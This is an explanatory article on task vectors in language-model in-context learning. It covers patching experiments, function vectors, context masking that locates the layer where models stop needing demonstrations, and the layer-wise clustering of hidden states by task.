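# Task vectors in in-context learning: where language models turn examples into a task

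## What would it mean for a model to compress examples into a vector?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Take this prompt:

> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Germany →

A capable model continues with "Berlin". The prompt never mentions capitals, and with other examples the correct answer for "Germany" could have been "German" or "Europe", so the two examples must determine the answer. Each input-output pair is a *demonstration*. "Germany" is the *query*, "Paris" and "Tokyo" are *answer tokens*, and the last arrow is the *final separator*, the token at which the model predicts its answer.

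*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that the model condenses the demonstrations into a single vector that represents the task, then applies that vector to the query. The proposal's implications depend on how information moves inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a starting vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. LLaMA 13B, one of the models that Hendel and colleagues used, has 40 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers. If we count each word and arrow as one token and ignore the commas, the capitals prompt has eight tokens and therefore 320 hidden states, and the proposal is about one of these.

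A layer works by addition. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head. Every component adds to a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

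The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another. An attention head scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current hidden state. Each layer repeats this process. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the hidden states over "France → Paris" cannot depend on "Germany", which comes later, but the hidden state at the last arrow can depend on the whole prompt.

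After its last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, $W_U h_\ell$, and lists the tokens that score highest. Hendel and colleagues did this with a country-to-capital vector from LLaMA 13B. The top ten included "capital" and "cities", which appeared nowhere in the prompt, along with "Paris", "Madrid" and some unrelated tokens such as "Conc". In Pythia 12B, the same method produced "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters, yet patching that vector into a prompt without examples still raised the model's accuracy well above its unaided level. An uninformative read-out is therefore poor evidence that a vector lacks information about the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model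 internals, explains that such read-outs can fail because a middle layer need not store information in the format that the output layer expects.

### The claim as an equation

Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer. The claim of Hendel and colleagues is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$$

Here $A$ is a "learning algorithm" that turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = A(S)$ without seeing the query, and $f$ is a "rule application" that answers the query from $\theta$ without seeing the demonstrations. This framing comes from statistical learning theory. A linear classifier, for example, computes $\theta \cdot x$, and the training data are no longer needed once they have been used to choose $\theta$. On this view, the demonstrations likewise pick one function from a family indexed by $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues place $A$ in the first $L$ layers,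 which compute $\theta$ at the final separator, and $f$ in the remaining layers, which combine $\theta$ with the query $x$.

The equation holds trivially for any model if $A$ returns $S$ unchanged and $f$ is the transformer. It becomes a substantive claim with two restrictions, that $\theta$ is one hidden state and that $f$ is the same model running on the query alone. Even then, a vector of 5,120 numbers probably has room to store two countries and their capitals word for word, so $\theta$ could still be a list of examples rather than a rule. If $\theta$ represents the task, it should hardly change when Italy and Peru replace France and Japan in the examples. Hendel and colleagues test that stability separately.

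The architecture doesn't force $A$ to ignore the query or $f$ to ignore the demonstrations, so if this separation exists, training produced it. The last arrow comes after "Germany" and can attend to it from the first layer onwards. By layer 15, the arrow's hidden state may therefore hold "capital of Germany" or "Berlin" rather than "capital of" in general. Similarly, $f$ can use the demonstrations because the model can still attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo" at layers 16 and 39.

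Some evidence suggests that the compression is only approximate. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks such as linear regression. They count a task vector as formed when inserting it gives performance close to in-context learning and better than the model achieves with no examples. In one regression set-up, the inserted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, against about 1.2 for random prediction, though the full prompt did somewhat better. They describe such vectors as often weak and entangled with information about the query. For language models, *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the change demonstrations make to a hidden state varies from query to query, so no fixed vector can reproduce it. This suggests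 that the hidden state in an ordinary run mixes task and query information, and that a query-free $\theta$ is a cleaned-up version of it. The equation can still hold, because $f$ can treat each query differently.

### A model that compares instead

A model could do in-context learning without such a vector. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, stores every example and never holds a summary of the task. When a query arrives, it finds the most similar stored input and copies that example's output.

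Attention seems well suited to this because a head compares one position with all the earlier ones and retrieves information from them. Barez and colleagues describe a known example, the induction circuit, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One head writes each token's identity onto the position after it. When the model predicts the next token, a head in a later layer uses that information to find what followed B last time and copies it.

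Plain copying fails on capitals, though. If the stored input most like "Germany" is "France", the method answers "Paris". It would do better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, because the right label usually appears in the demonstrations already. A more capable model could use the relation between the input and output in each demonstration, not just the output. It could reach "Berlin" that way while still reading both demonstrations in its last layers. An experiment can distinguish this model from a compressing one by removing the demonstrations halfway through the layers, when this model still needs them but a compressing model already has its vector.

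### Two relatives of the task vector

The term "task vector" was in use before 2023. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on a task and gave the name to the difference between the new weights and the old ones, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding this vector to a model's weights improves the model at the task, and subtracting it makes it worse. When they built a vector from toxic comments and subtracted it from GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues credit them in a footnote and reuse the name because the motivation is similar. However, the earlier vector has one entry for every weight and changes the model for all prompts, whereas Hendel and colleagues' vector is a hidden state, which has a few thousand entries and changes a single run.

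A *function vector* is more closely related to a task vector. Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task. The experimenter adds it to a hidden state instead of overwriting the state.

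Across six tasks with no demonstrations, adding function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding a plain average of whole hidden states raised it to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors overwrite the hidden state instead of being added to it, so these results don't compare function vectors with task vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compares the two methods directly and concludes that they extract similar kinds of transferable task representation.

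### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest test is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. A researcher collects the states at the last arrow from many prompts about capitals and many about official languages, then checks whether the classifier can tell which task each state came from. If it can, the states contain information about the task, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties, such as tense, even from models that cannot use the property for their task. The logit lens has the same weakness because it also only reads the hidden states.

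*Patching* intervenes. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, runs the model on a second prompt, and overwrites the corresponding state with the saved one. For task vectors the first prompt has demonstrations and the second is a bare "Germany →". Barez and colleagues give a standard score for the result, which for accuracies reads

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{without demonstrations}}{\text{with demonstrations} - \text{without demonstrations}}$$

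Suppose a model names 20% of capitals correctly unaided, 90% with demonstrations and 76% after patching. Patching recovers 56 of the 70 percentage points that demonstrations add, so the recovery score is 0.8. The patched run also keeps 84% of the accuracy with demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues use this second, higher kind of figure when they report that patching maintains 80–90% of ordinary accuracy. The recovery score becomes unstable on tasks that the model does almost as well without demonstrations, because the denominator approaches zero.

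Patching results can also mislead in less obvious ways. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts. A prompt with demonstrations differs from a bare one in both its task and its format, a list of pairs with one-word answers, and the patched state may carry information about both. They also point out that a state from layer 15 depends on the computations of every earlier layer, so a successful patch there doesn't show that layer 15 computed the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that the saved state may be incompatible with the run it is patched into, in which case a failed patch is only weak evidence that the state doesn't encode the task.

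*Context masking* keeps the whole prompt but blocks attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. If the model still outputs "Berlin", those layers didn't need access to the demonstrations, so the method directly tests whether $f$ can work without $S$. It doesn't show whether $A$ ignores $x$, because the real query was present throughout. It also doesn't show that the task is stored in one vector, because the "Germany" token could also have received information about the task from the demonstrations in earlier layers, and the last arrow can still attend to that token.

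*Ablation* removes something from an otherwise normal run and checks for damage. The experimenter can replace a state with zeros, with an average over many prompts, or with a state from a prompt that lacks the task. A finer version removes only what a probe found. If the probe detects the task along a direction $w$, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

deletes that direction and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Damage suggests that the model was using the deleted part. An absence of damage is harder to interpret, since other components sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one case in which backup components made up about 70% of the lost effect.

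### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

Suppose that halfway through a model's layers, the hidden states at three tokens encode "the task is capitals": the last arrow, "Germany", and the comma after "Tokyo". The later layers output the capital if the state at either the arrow or "Germany" encodes the task. They don't use the state at the comma.

A probe finds the task in all three places, so it is *decodable* from each, even though the comma's state has no effect on the output. The arrow's state is *sufficient*, because copying it into a bare "Germany →" makes the model output "Berlin". But it is not *necessary*. If we overwrite it in the full prompt with a state that lacks the task, the model still outputs "Berlin", because "Germany" also carries the task.

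If one rule changes so that the later layers need the task at both the arrow and "Germany", overwriting the arrow's state in the full prompt destroys the answer, but copying that state alone into the bare prompt doesn't produce it. The arrow's state is now necessary but no longer sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with OR and AND gates, and stress that neither property implies the other. A real model can also still answer after the state is overwritten, because a later layer can rebuild the erased information from the demonstrations.

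Patching a vector into a bare prompt tests whether one hidden state is sufficient to make the model do the task. The experiment doesn't show whether that hidden state is necessary, meaning that the model depends on it when the prompt includes the demonstrations. Barez and colleagues expect that one condition will often hold without the other. In their account, a set of components that explains a behaviour is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

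## How is a task vector extracted, and what happens when it is patched into a new prompt?

To test their equation, Hendel and colleagues needed to compute a vector without the real query and an answer without the demonstrations. An ordinary prompt allows neither, because the last arrow can attend to the query and the demonstrations at every layer. The researchers therefore computed the vector and the answer in separate runs of the model.

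### The procedure

For the capitals task and the query "Germany", the steps are:

1. Write the demonstrations, then a *dummy query* (some other input of the same kind), then an arrow: "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →".
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
3. Start a new run on the bare prompt "Germany →".
4. At layer $L$ of the new run, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$. Let the remaining layers finish and take the model's next token as its answer.

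With $x'$ for the dummy query and $h_L^{\to}$ for the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$, this amounts to

$$\theta = h_L^{\to}([S, x']), \qquad \hat{y} = T(x) \ \text{ with } \ h_L^{\to} \leftarrow \theta$$

The dummy query stops $\theta$ from depending on the real query. A state saved from a prompt that ends in "Germany" might already contain "Berlin", in which case patching it would only copy the answer. A state saved after the dummy query "Peru" might contain "Lima", but it is unlikely to contain "Berlin", because "Germany" is not the query in that prompt. If the patched run outputs "Berlin", the later layers must have combined $\theta$ with "Germany".

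$\theta$ still depends on the dummy query, so it may carry some information about Peru into the second run. This makes the test harder to pass, because a vector that mostly encoded "Lima" would make the model output "Lima", which counts as an error. Hendel and colleagues also tried to keep the query out of $\theta$ by blocking the arrow's attention to it, but performance was poor. That failure is hard to interpret, since the model was never trained with the arrow's attention to its input blocked.

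The bare prompt removes the other dependence, because the second run has no demonstrations for the later layers to attend to. The "Germany" token cannot have picked up task information from demonstrations either, so $\theta$ is the model's only source of information that the task is to name a capital. The arrow in the bare prompt is a placeholder, and any other token would work because the patch overwrites whatever it held.

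### Choosing the layer

The procedure does not specify which layer $L$ to use. The architecture guarantees that patching fails at both ends of the stack. Before the first layer, the arrow has the same starting vector in both prompts, so patching changes nothing. After the last layer, the arrow's state already determines the next token, so the patched run repeats the answer to the dummy query, "Lima". If patching works at all, it must work best somewhere in between.

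Hendel and colleagues tried different layers $L$ and picked the best one on a *development set*, data set aside for such choices. Picking the layer on the same queries used to measure the final accuracy would inflate the result, because some layers do well on a particular set of queries by luck.

For LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy averaged over all tasks peaked at a similar intermediate layer. The curves for GPT-J and Pythia looked much the same. Patching must fail at both ends of the network, so a peak in the middle is only weak support for a two-stage account. The height of the peak is better evidence, because it means that at some layer the arrow's state holds enough about the task, is not yet dominated by the dummy query's answer, and leaves the model enough layers to answer the real query. The similar peak layer across models of different depths is also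 a finding, since nothing in the procedure forces it.

These curves average over tasks, and the best layer may vary from task to task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* therefore searched for the best layer separately for each model and task, using 50 development queries and prompts with eight demonstrations. The best layer sometimes differed between tasks but was mostly near the middle of the model.

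### Accuracy on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks. Six are algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last item of a short list. The other twelve are split evenly among translation, grammar (such as changing present tense to past) and factual knowledge. Every correct answer is a single token, so the model's answer can be checked from one prediction. The seven models, all from 2023 or earlier, are LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

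For each model and task, they measured accuracy with the full prompt, with the bare prompt, and with the bare prompt plus the patch. The last two conditions differ only in the patch, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from $\theta$.

Averaged over the 18 tasks, patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that each model reached with demonstrations, while the bare prompt gave only 10–20% accuracy. GPT-J kept the smallest share (83%), with 12% accuracy on the bare prompt, 68% after patching and 81% with demonstrations. LLaMA 13B kept the largest share (91%), with accuracies of 15%, 79% and 87%. Larger models didn't always keep more. LLaMA 30B was more accurate than LLaMA 13B with demonstrations (90% against 87%) but about a percentage point less accurate after patching.

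Unaided accuracy is low mostly because a bare prompt doesn't specify a task. All seven models scored 0% at capitalizing a lowercase letter when the prompt contained only the letter and an arrow, and 100% when it also included demonstrations. For tasks like this, the vector only has to specify the task, because the model can already perform it.

### Results for individual tasks

The results behind the averages vary widely. The accuracies in the table below come from Hendel and colleagues. The last column gives the recovery score from the previous section, which is the share of the improvement from demonstrations that patching reproduces.

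| Task | Model | Bare prompt | Patched | With demonstrations | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 97% |
| English to Spanish | LLaMA 13B | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 95% |
| English to Spanish | Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Spanish to English | Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 92% |
| Uppercase to lowercase | GPT-J 6B | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 46% |
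| Next letter | Pythia 12B | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 133% |
| First item of a list | LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% |

On the capitals task, LLaMA 13B's accuracy is 0.17 at baseline, 0.86 with demonstrations, and 0.84 with the patch, so the patch recovers 97% of the gain from demonstrations. For Pythia 2.8B translating from English to Spanish, demonstrations raise accuracy by 0.66 and the patch raises it by only 0.16, or 24% of that gain.

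Pythia 2.8B can translate these words from English to Spanish, since it gets 76% of them right with demonstrations. Its task vector for Spanish to English recovers 92% of the gap, and LLaMA 13B's task vector for English to Spanish recovers 95%. So the failure can't be explained by Spanish, translation in general, or Pythia 2.8B's task vectors in general.

Patching recovers less than half of the gap in six of the 126 combinations of model and task. Four of the six are translations from English into Spanish or French, by GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B or Pythia 6.9B. The other two are GPT-J converting capitals to lowercase and Pythia 2.8B giving the previous letter of the alphabet. The translations may fail because these models tend to follow an English word with more English, and a single patched state is too weak to overcome this without Spanish or French answers in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues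 don't test this explanation. These failures are hard to see in an average. Pythia 2.8B still keeps 86% of its overall accuracy despite doing badly on two of its four translation tasks.

Small differences in these results mean little. The patched accuracies and the accuracies with demonstrations are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test queries per task. If so, 0.84 and 0.86 on capitals differ by one correct answer, while 0.26 and 0.76 on English to Spanish differ by 25, far too many to be chance.

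The score can be misleading when its denominator, the gain from demonstrations, is small, as in the list task. Given a list such as "a,b,c" and an arrow, LLaMA 30B usually outputs the first item even without demonstrations. Demonstrations add only four percentage points and the patch adds two, so the resulting score of 50% doesn't show that the task vector is poor.

More surprisingly, Pythia 12B does better on the next-letter task with the patch than with the demonstrations that produced it. Four of the other six models also do better with the patch, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found a much larger effect in models that accept images as well as text. They gave the model Idefics2 text demonstrations of a task, followed by a picture as the query. Across six tasks, this full prompt gave 18% accuracy,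 while patching a vector from the text demonstrations into a run with only the picture gave 51%. With the full prompt, the model often described or repeated its input instead of doing the task. Luo and colleagues conclude that the text demonstrations produced a task vector, but the model failed to apply it to the picture.

If a patched run can beat the ordinary run, the two must sometimes compute their answers differently. So a patched run that reaches 80–90% of the ordinary accuracy hasn't necessarily reproduced 80–90% of what the model ordinarily does.

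### Similarity between vectors

If a task vector represents a rule rather than a list of examples, it should stay stable when the demonstrations change. To test this, Hendel and colleagues generated 50 vectors for each task with LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same category tended to lie near each other. Because t-SNE can distort distances, they also measured distances between the original vectors and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

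This clustering is evidence that the vectors don't mostly encode individual examples, but it's weaker evidence that what they share is a rule. Prompts about capitals all have countries as inputs and cities as outputs, so vectors that encoded only those two facts would also cluster. Comparing tasks with the same kinds of input and output is more informative. "Next letter" and "previous letter" both turn one lowercase letter into another, so vectors that encoded only the kinds of input and output couldn't separate them, yet each task has its own cluster.

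Luo and colleagues varied the prompts more drastically, giving some demonstrations as text and others as pictures. The task vectors still clustered by task, although the hidden states for the words and pictures themselves, taken from the same layer, did not. This would be hard to explain if the vectors mainly preserved the surface form of the examples.

The clusters have some spread. Hendel and colleagues changed the demonstrations and the dummy query together, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each.

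### Reading the vectors as words

The logit lens gives some idea of what the vectors contain. In LLaMA 13B, the country-to-capital vector produced "capital", and the previous-letter vector produced "alphabet" and "preceding". The top 20 tokens for French to English included "English" and "translate". None of these words appeared in the prompts, so the model can't have copied them. Hendel and colleagues take them as evidence that $\theta$ carries meaningful information about the task.

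For GPT-J, the top tokens are mostly examples of possible answers, whereas LLaMA 13B's list also has words that describe the task. For turning a verb into its "-ing" form, GPT-J's top 20 tokens are all "-ing" words, such as "getting", "storing" and "working". For capitals, most of the list is city names, starting with "London" and "Paris".

After patching, GPT-J gets 72% of capitals right. If the vector only favoured certain cities, the model would give the same answer to every query, so its later layers must use the query to choose among cities. The vector could encode "name the capital", but the result is also consistent with it encoding only "name a city", which might be enough for the model to get from "Germany" to "Berlin".

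As with Pythia 12B, a vector can work well even when the tokens read out from it reveal little about the task. LLaMA 13B's vector for the "-ing" task gives mostly unrelated tokens, including "Lorenzo", "Isabel" and "Roberto", but patching it in produces 96% accuracy, the same as the full prompt.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

Patching into a bare prompt shows that the later layers can do a task without demonstrations, but they might still use demonstrations directly when those are present. Hendel and colleagues tested this by leaving the demonstrations in place and patching in a vector for a different task.

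The experiment uses pairs of tasks that accept the same inputs but require different outputs. Suppose the demonstrations show the next letter of the alphabet and the query is "c", so the correct continuation is "d". The experimenter then overwrites the last arrow's state with a vector from demonstrations of capitalising a letter. If the model now outputs "C", it has followed the vector instead of the examples in its prompt.

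| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the patched vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, before patching | Accuracy on the vector's task, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalise | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In all three pairs, the model mostly performed the task encoded in the vector. This is a harder test than patching into a bare prompt, because the demonstrations remain available at every layer and the query token may already carry information about the demonstrated task. A model that answered by comparing the query with each demonstration in its last layers should have continued to output "d".

 

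The list result is weaker evidence than the other two, because the three LLaMA models already output the first item of a list 77–96% of the time from a bare prompt. If the patch only erased the arrow's information about "last item", a LLaMA model might return to that default and score about as well. The other two pairs don't have this problem, because every model scores 0% from a bare prompt on both capitalising a letter and producing the "-ing" form. The models' answers on those tasks must therefore come from the patched vector.

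The reported figures don't include how often the patched model still did the demonstrated task. In the next-letter pair, 23% of answers were not the capital letter. If most of those were the next letter, the demonstrations still had considerable influence, but if most were unrelated tokens, the patch had simply worked imperfectly. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the shortfall reflects the usual loss of accuracy from patching, perhaps made worse by the conflicting demonstrations.

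The test also always replaces one task with another, so it shows whether the model follows the patched vector or the demonstrations when they conflict. An ablation that removes the task vector without substituting another would be needed to show whether the later layers can recover the task from the demonstrations.

### Limits and later models

Hendel and colleagues point out that their tasks are simple, and in-context learning also handles harder problems, such as arithmetic reasoning, that may need more than one vector. They tested only single-token answers, so each patch had to influence only one prediction. They don't explain how the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks build or use the vector.

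Later experiments reproduced the main result on newer models, but not for every task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, patching worked on 12 of 14 simple tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models, but on two counting tasks it recovered less than half of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on a much broader set of tasks. Patching again worked best at an intermediate layer, the 15th, but many tasks gained little from it. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a single vector works as well as demonstrations on a knowledge task but poorly when the model has to sort inputs into categories.

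## At which layer does the model stop needing the examples?

The layer at which a patched vector works best depends partly on how many layers remain to use it, so it may differ from the layer at which the model stops needing the demonstrations in an ordinary run. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for the latter directly, using context masking. They tested translation, which requires the model to write a whole sentence instead of a single token.

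### Blocking attention from a chosen layer

An attention head computes a vector $q_i$ for the current position $i$ and a vector $k_j$ for each earlier position $j$. The larger the product $q_i \cdot k_j$, the more weight position $i$ gives to position $j$. Sia and colleagues add a mask to this score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + m(j,u), \qquad m(j,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_j \notin u \\ -\infty & \text{if } x_j \in u \end{cases}$$

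Here $u$ is the set of tokens to hide. The head exponentiates the scores to get its attention weights, so a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero. The researchers apply the mask from layer $\ell$ onward, evaluate the translations, and repeat for each $\ell$.

If $\ell$ is 20, layers 1 to 19 can attend to the demonstrations as usual. From layer 20 on, the model can attend only to the sentence to be translated, the final separator and the tokens it has generated so far. If the translation is still good, the hidden states at those tokens already hold what the model needed from the demonstrations.

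The main prompts contained five pairs of English and French sentences, marked only with "Q:" and "A:". The researchers chose these neutral markers because "English:" and "French:" were enough to make the stronger models translate without any examples. The examples therefore only have to show the model which of its existing abilities to use, so the experiment tests task recognition rather than task learning.

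### Three phases in translation

Sia and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. When the mask starts in the early layers, the score stays close to zero, and moving the mask up a layer changes little. In the middle layers, moving it up produces jumps of over 20 points. The score then levels off near that of the unmasked model, well before the last layer. They call the start of this plateau the "task recognition" point.

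GPT-Neo 2.7B reaches its plateau around layer 25 of 32, BLOOM 3B around layers 15–20 of 30, and LLaMA 7B around layers 13–15 of 32. Translation into English generally plateaus earlier than translation out of it. The researchers expected this because English dominates the training data. For LLaMA 7B, they also report plateaus at about layer 14 into English and 18 into French, so the 13–15 range is too early for translation into French.

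The number of demonstrations has little effect on the layer at which the model stops needing them. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, changing the number affected scores when the mask started in the middle layers, but the plateau began at the same layer. If extra examples let a model identify the task in fewer layers, the plateau should have begun at an earlier layer.

An instruction to translate helped GPT-Neo and BLOOM once they had partly processed the examples. Given only the instruction, both models scored almost zero. But when Sia and colleagues masked the examples and left the instruction visible, the models reached their unmasked score at an earlier layer.

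The masked model may extract the task again for every word of the translation, because each new word passes through the early layers, where the model can still attend to the demonstrations. A plateau at layer 14 means that attending to them in layers 1 to 13 is enough, whether the model does so once or for every word.

### Do the late layers need attention at all?

A plateau would also appear if late layers did not use attention at all. To test this, Sia and colleagues masked the entire input, including the sentence to be translated, from layer $\ell$ onwards, leaving only the generated text visible. Performance recovered only when masking began at a much later layer, and in GPT-Neo and LLaMA 7B it never reached the unmasked level. The late layers still need the source sentence after they stop needing the examples, as the two-stage account predicts.

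Another experiment removed all attention from one layer at a time. For LLaMA 7B translating into French, this did the most damage around layers 15–18, where the masking curve also rose most steeply. For GPT-Neo, it did damage around layers 10–15, well before the model's plateau at layer 25. This test is less specific than context masking because it also blocks attention to the source sentence.

Sia, Mueller and Duh added newer models and a second task in the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* Llama-3.1-8B went from almost no translation ability to nearly its best within a few layers, levelling off at about layer 13 when translating into English and layer 16 into French. When the mask hid the query instead, performance began to recover much later and often levelled off only a few layers before the end.

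For the new task, models wrote Python programs from descriptions, and the researchers scored the programs by running them. StarCoder2, a model family specialised in code, plateaued at layer 19 in its 3B version and at layers 20–23 in its 7B version. Llama 2 7B, which is poor at this task, improved only gradually as the mask moved up. A clear recognition point may therefore require a model that can already do the task well. The StarCoder2 result is also limited as evidence about demonstrations, because with a visible instruction the model needed no examples to recognise that it should write Python.

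The NeurIPS version also used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed, in one layer at a time. Without this training, and with no examples or instructions, Llama-3.1-8B continued in the source language instead of translating. With 400 training sentences, it learned to translate French into English when the matrices were in roughly layers 10–15, but hardly at all when they were in later layers. Four hundred sentences are unlikely to teach a model a language, so the training probably supplied the missing signal that the task was translation. The training worked best before or around the layers where examples would have supplied that signal.

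### The claimed 45% saving

If later layers never use the demonstrations, the computer can skip all processing of those tokens there, including the feed-forward networks. For a model with $n$ layers, a plateau at layer $r$ and $k$ demonstrations, Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With 32 layers, a plateau at layer 14 and five demonstrations, this gives $18/32 \times 5/6$, or 47%. The paper's abstract gives 45%, and the body of the NeurIPS version gives about 50%.

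This saving was calculated, not timed, and the calculation assumes that the query is as long as one demonstration and ignores the computation needed to generate text. The saving depends heavily on $r$. It falls to 36% using LLaMA 7B's plateau at layer 18 for French, and to 18% using GPT-Neo's at layer 25. Anyone using the method would first need to find the plateau for their own model and task.

### How tightly the hidden states cluster

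Context masking shows at which layer the model no longer needs the demonstrations, but not how the hidden state at the final separator has changed by then. *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *From Compression to Expression*) measured how strongly these states cluster by task at each layer.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and five letter tasks: copying a letter, capitalising it, or giving the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places ahead. Each task had 100 prompts, each with 15 demonstrations. All five tasks used the same queries, so only the demonstrations showed which task a prompt was for.

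For task $t$ at layer $\ell$, let $\bar h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the average hidden state and $\text{var}_t^{(\ell)}$ the mean squared distance of the individual states from that average. Jiang and colleagues compare the spread within tasks to the distance between them:

$$\text{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t \sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\text{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\|\bar h_t^{(\ell)} - \bar h_{t'}^{(\ell)}\|^2}$$

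Task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) is low when states from the same task lie close together relative to the gaps between tasks. If two tasks each have a variance of 1 and their averages are 2 units apart, the TDNV for that pair is 0.25.

TDNV falls through the early layers, reaches a minimum, then rises. Patching a task vector works best at the layer where TDNV is lowest, and the correct answer also starts to appear more often in the logit lens there. The rise makes sense if the model is now applying the task to the query. For "next letter", the states for "c" and "p" need to move apart as the first comes to encode "d" and the second "q".

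Jiang and colleagues measured which tokens influence each other by multiplying attention weights by their estimated effect on the prediction. In the shallow layers (1–14), the strongest connections ran from inputs to answers within demonstrations. In the intermediate layers (15–16), they ran to the final separator, and in the deep layers (17 onwards), they linked the query with that separator. The change therefore came about halfway through the model.

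TDNV on its own has the same weakness as a probe, because clustering doesn't show that the model uses the clusters. It is more informative because it agrees with the patching results. It can also help identify which layer to take a task vector from without a patching test at every layer.

The U-shaped curve is absent in an untrained model and develops during training. It also appears in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, larger ones generally had a lower minimum and did better both with demonstrations and with a patched task vector. These are very small models, so the trend may not continue in models with billions of parameters.

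More demonstrations lower TDNV at every layer. To study why, Jiang and colleagues split the task vector from prompt $i$ with $K$ demonstrations into three parts:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + [\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)] + [h_i(K) - \mu(K)]$$

Here $\mu(K)$ is the average vector with $K$ demonstrations, and $\mu(\infty)$ is its limit as $K$ grows. The first bracket is a bias shared by all prompts for the task, and the second is variation between prompts. The bias's size and the variance between prompts both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/K$.

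A simplified one-layer attention model gives this rate because it averages over the query and the $K$ demonstrations. The query has weight $1/(K+1)$, so one demonstration moves the average halfway to its limit and 15 move it 94% of the way. But repeating the same examples left both accuracy and TDNV almost unchanged in the researchers' experiments. Together with Sia and colleagues' result, this suggests that extra demonstrations make the task representation more precise without making it form at an earlier layer.

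By contrast, TDNV rises with the share of incorrect examples, although accuracy hardly falls until about 40% of them are wrong. When all the examples are wrong, the U-shape disappears. An error near the end of the prompt does more damage than one near the start, because later correct examples can partly compensate for an early error.

### A late jump in Llama-3-8B

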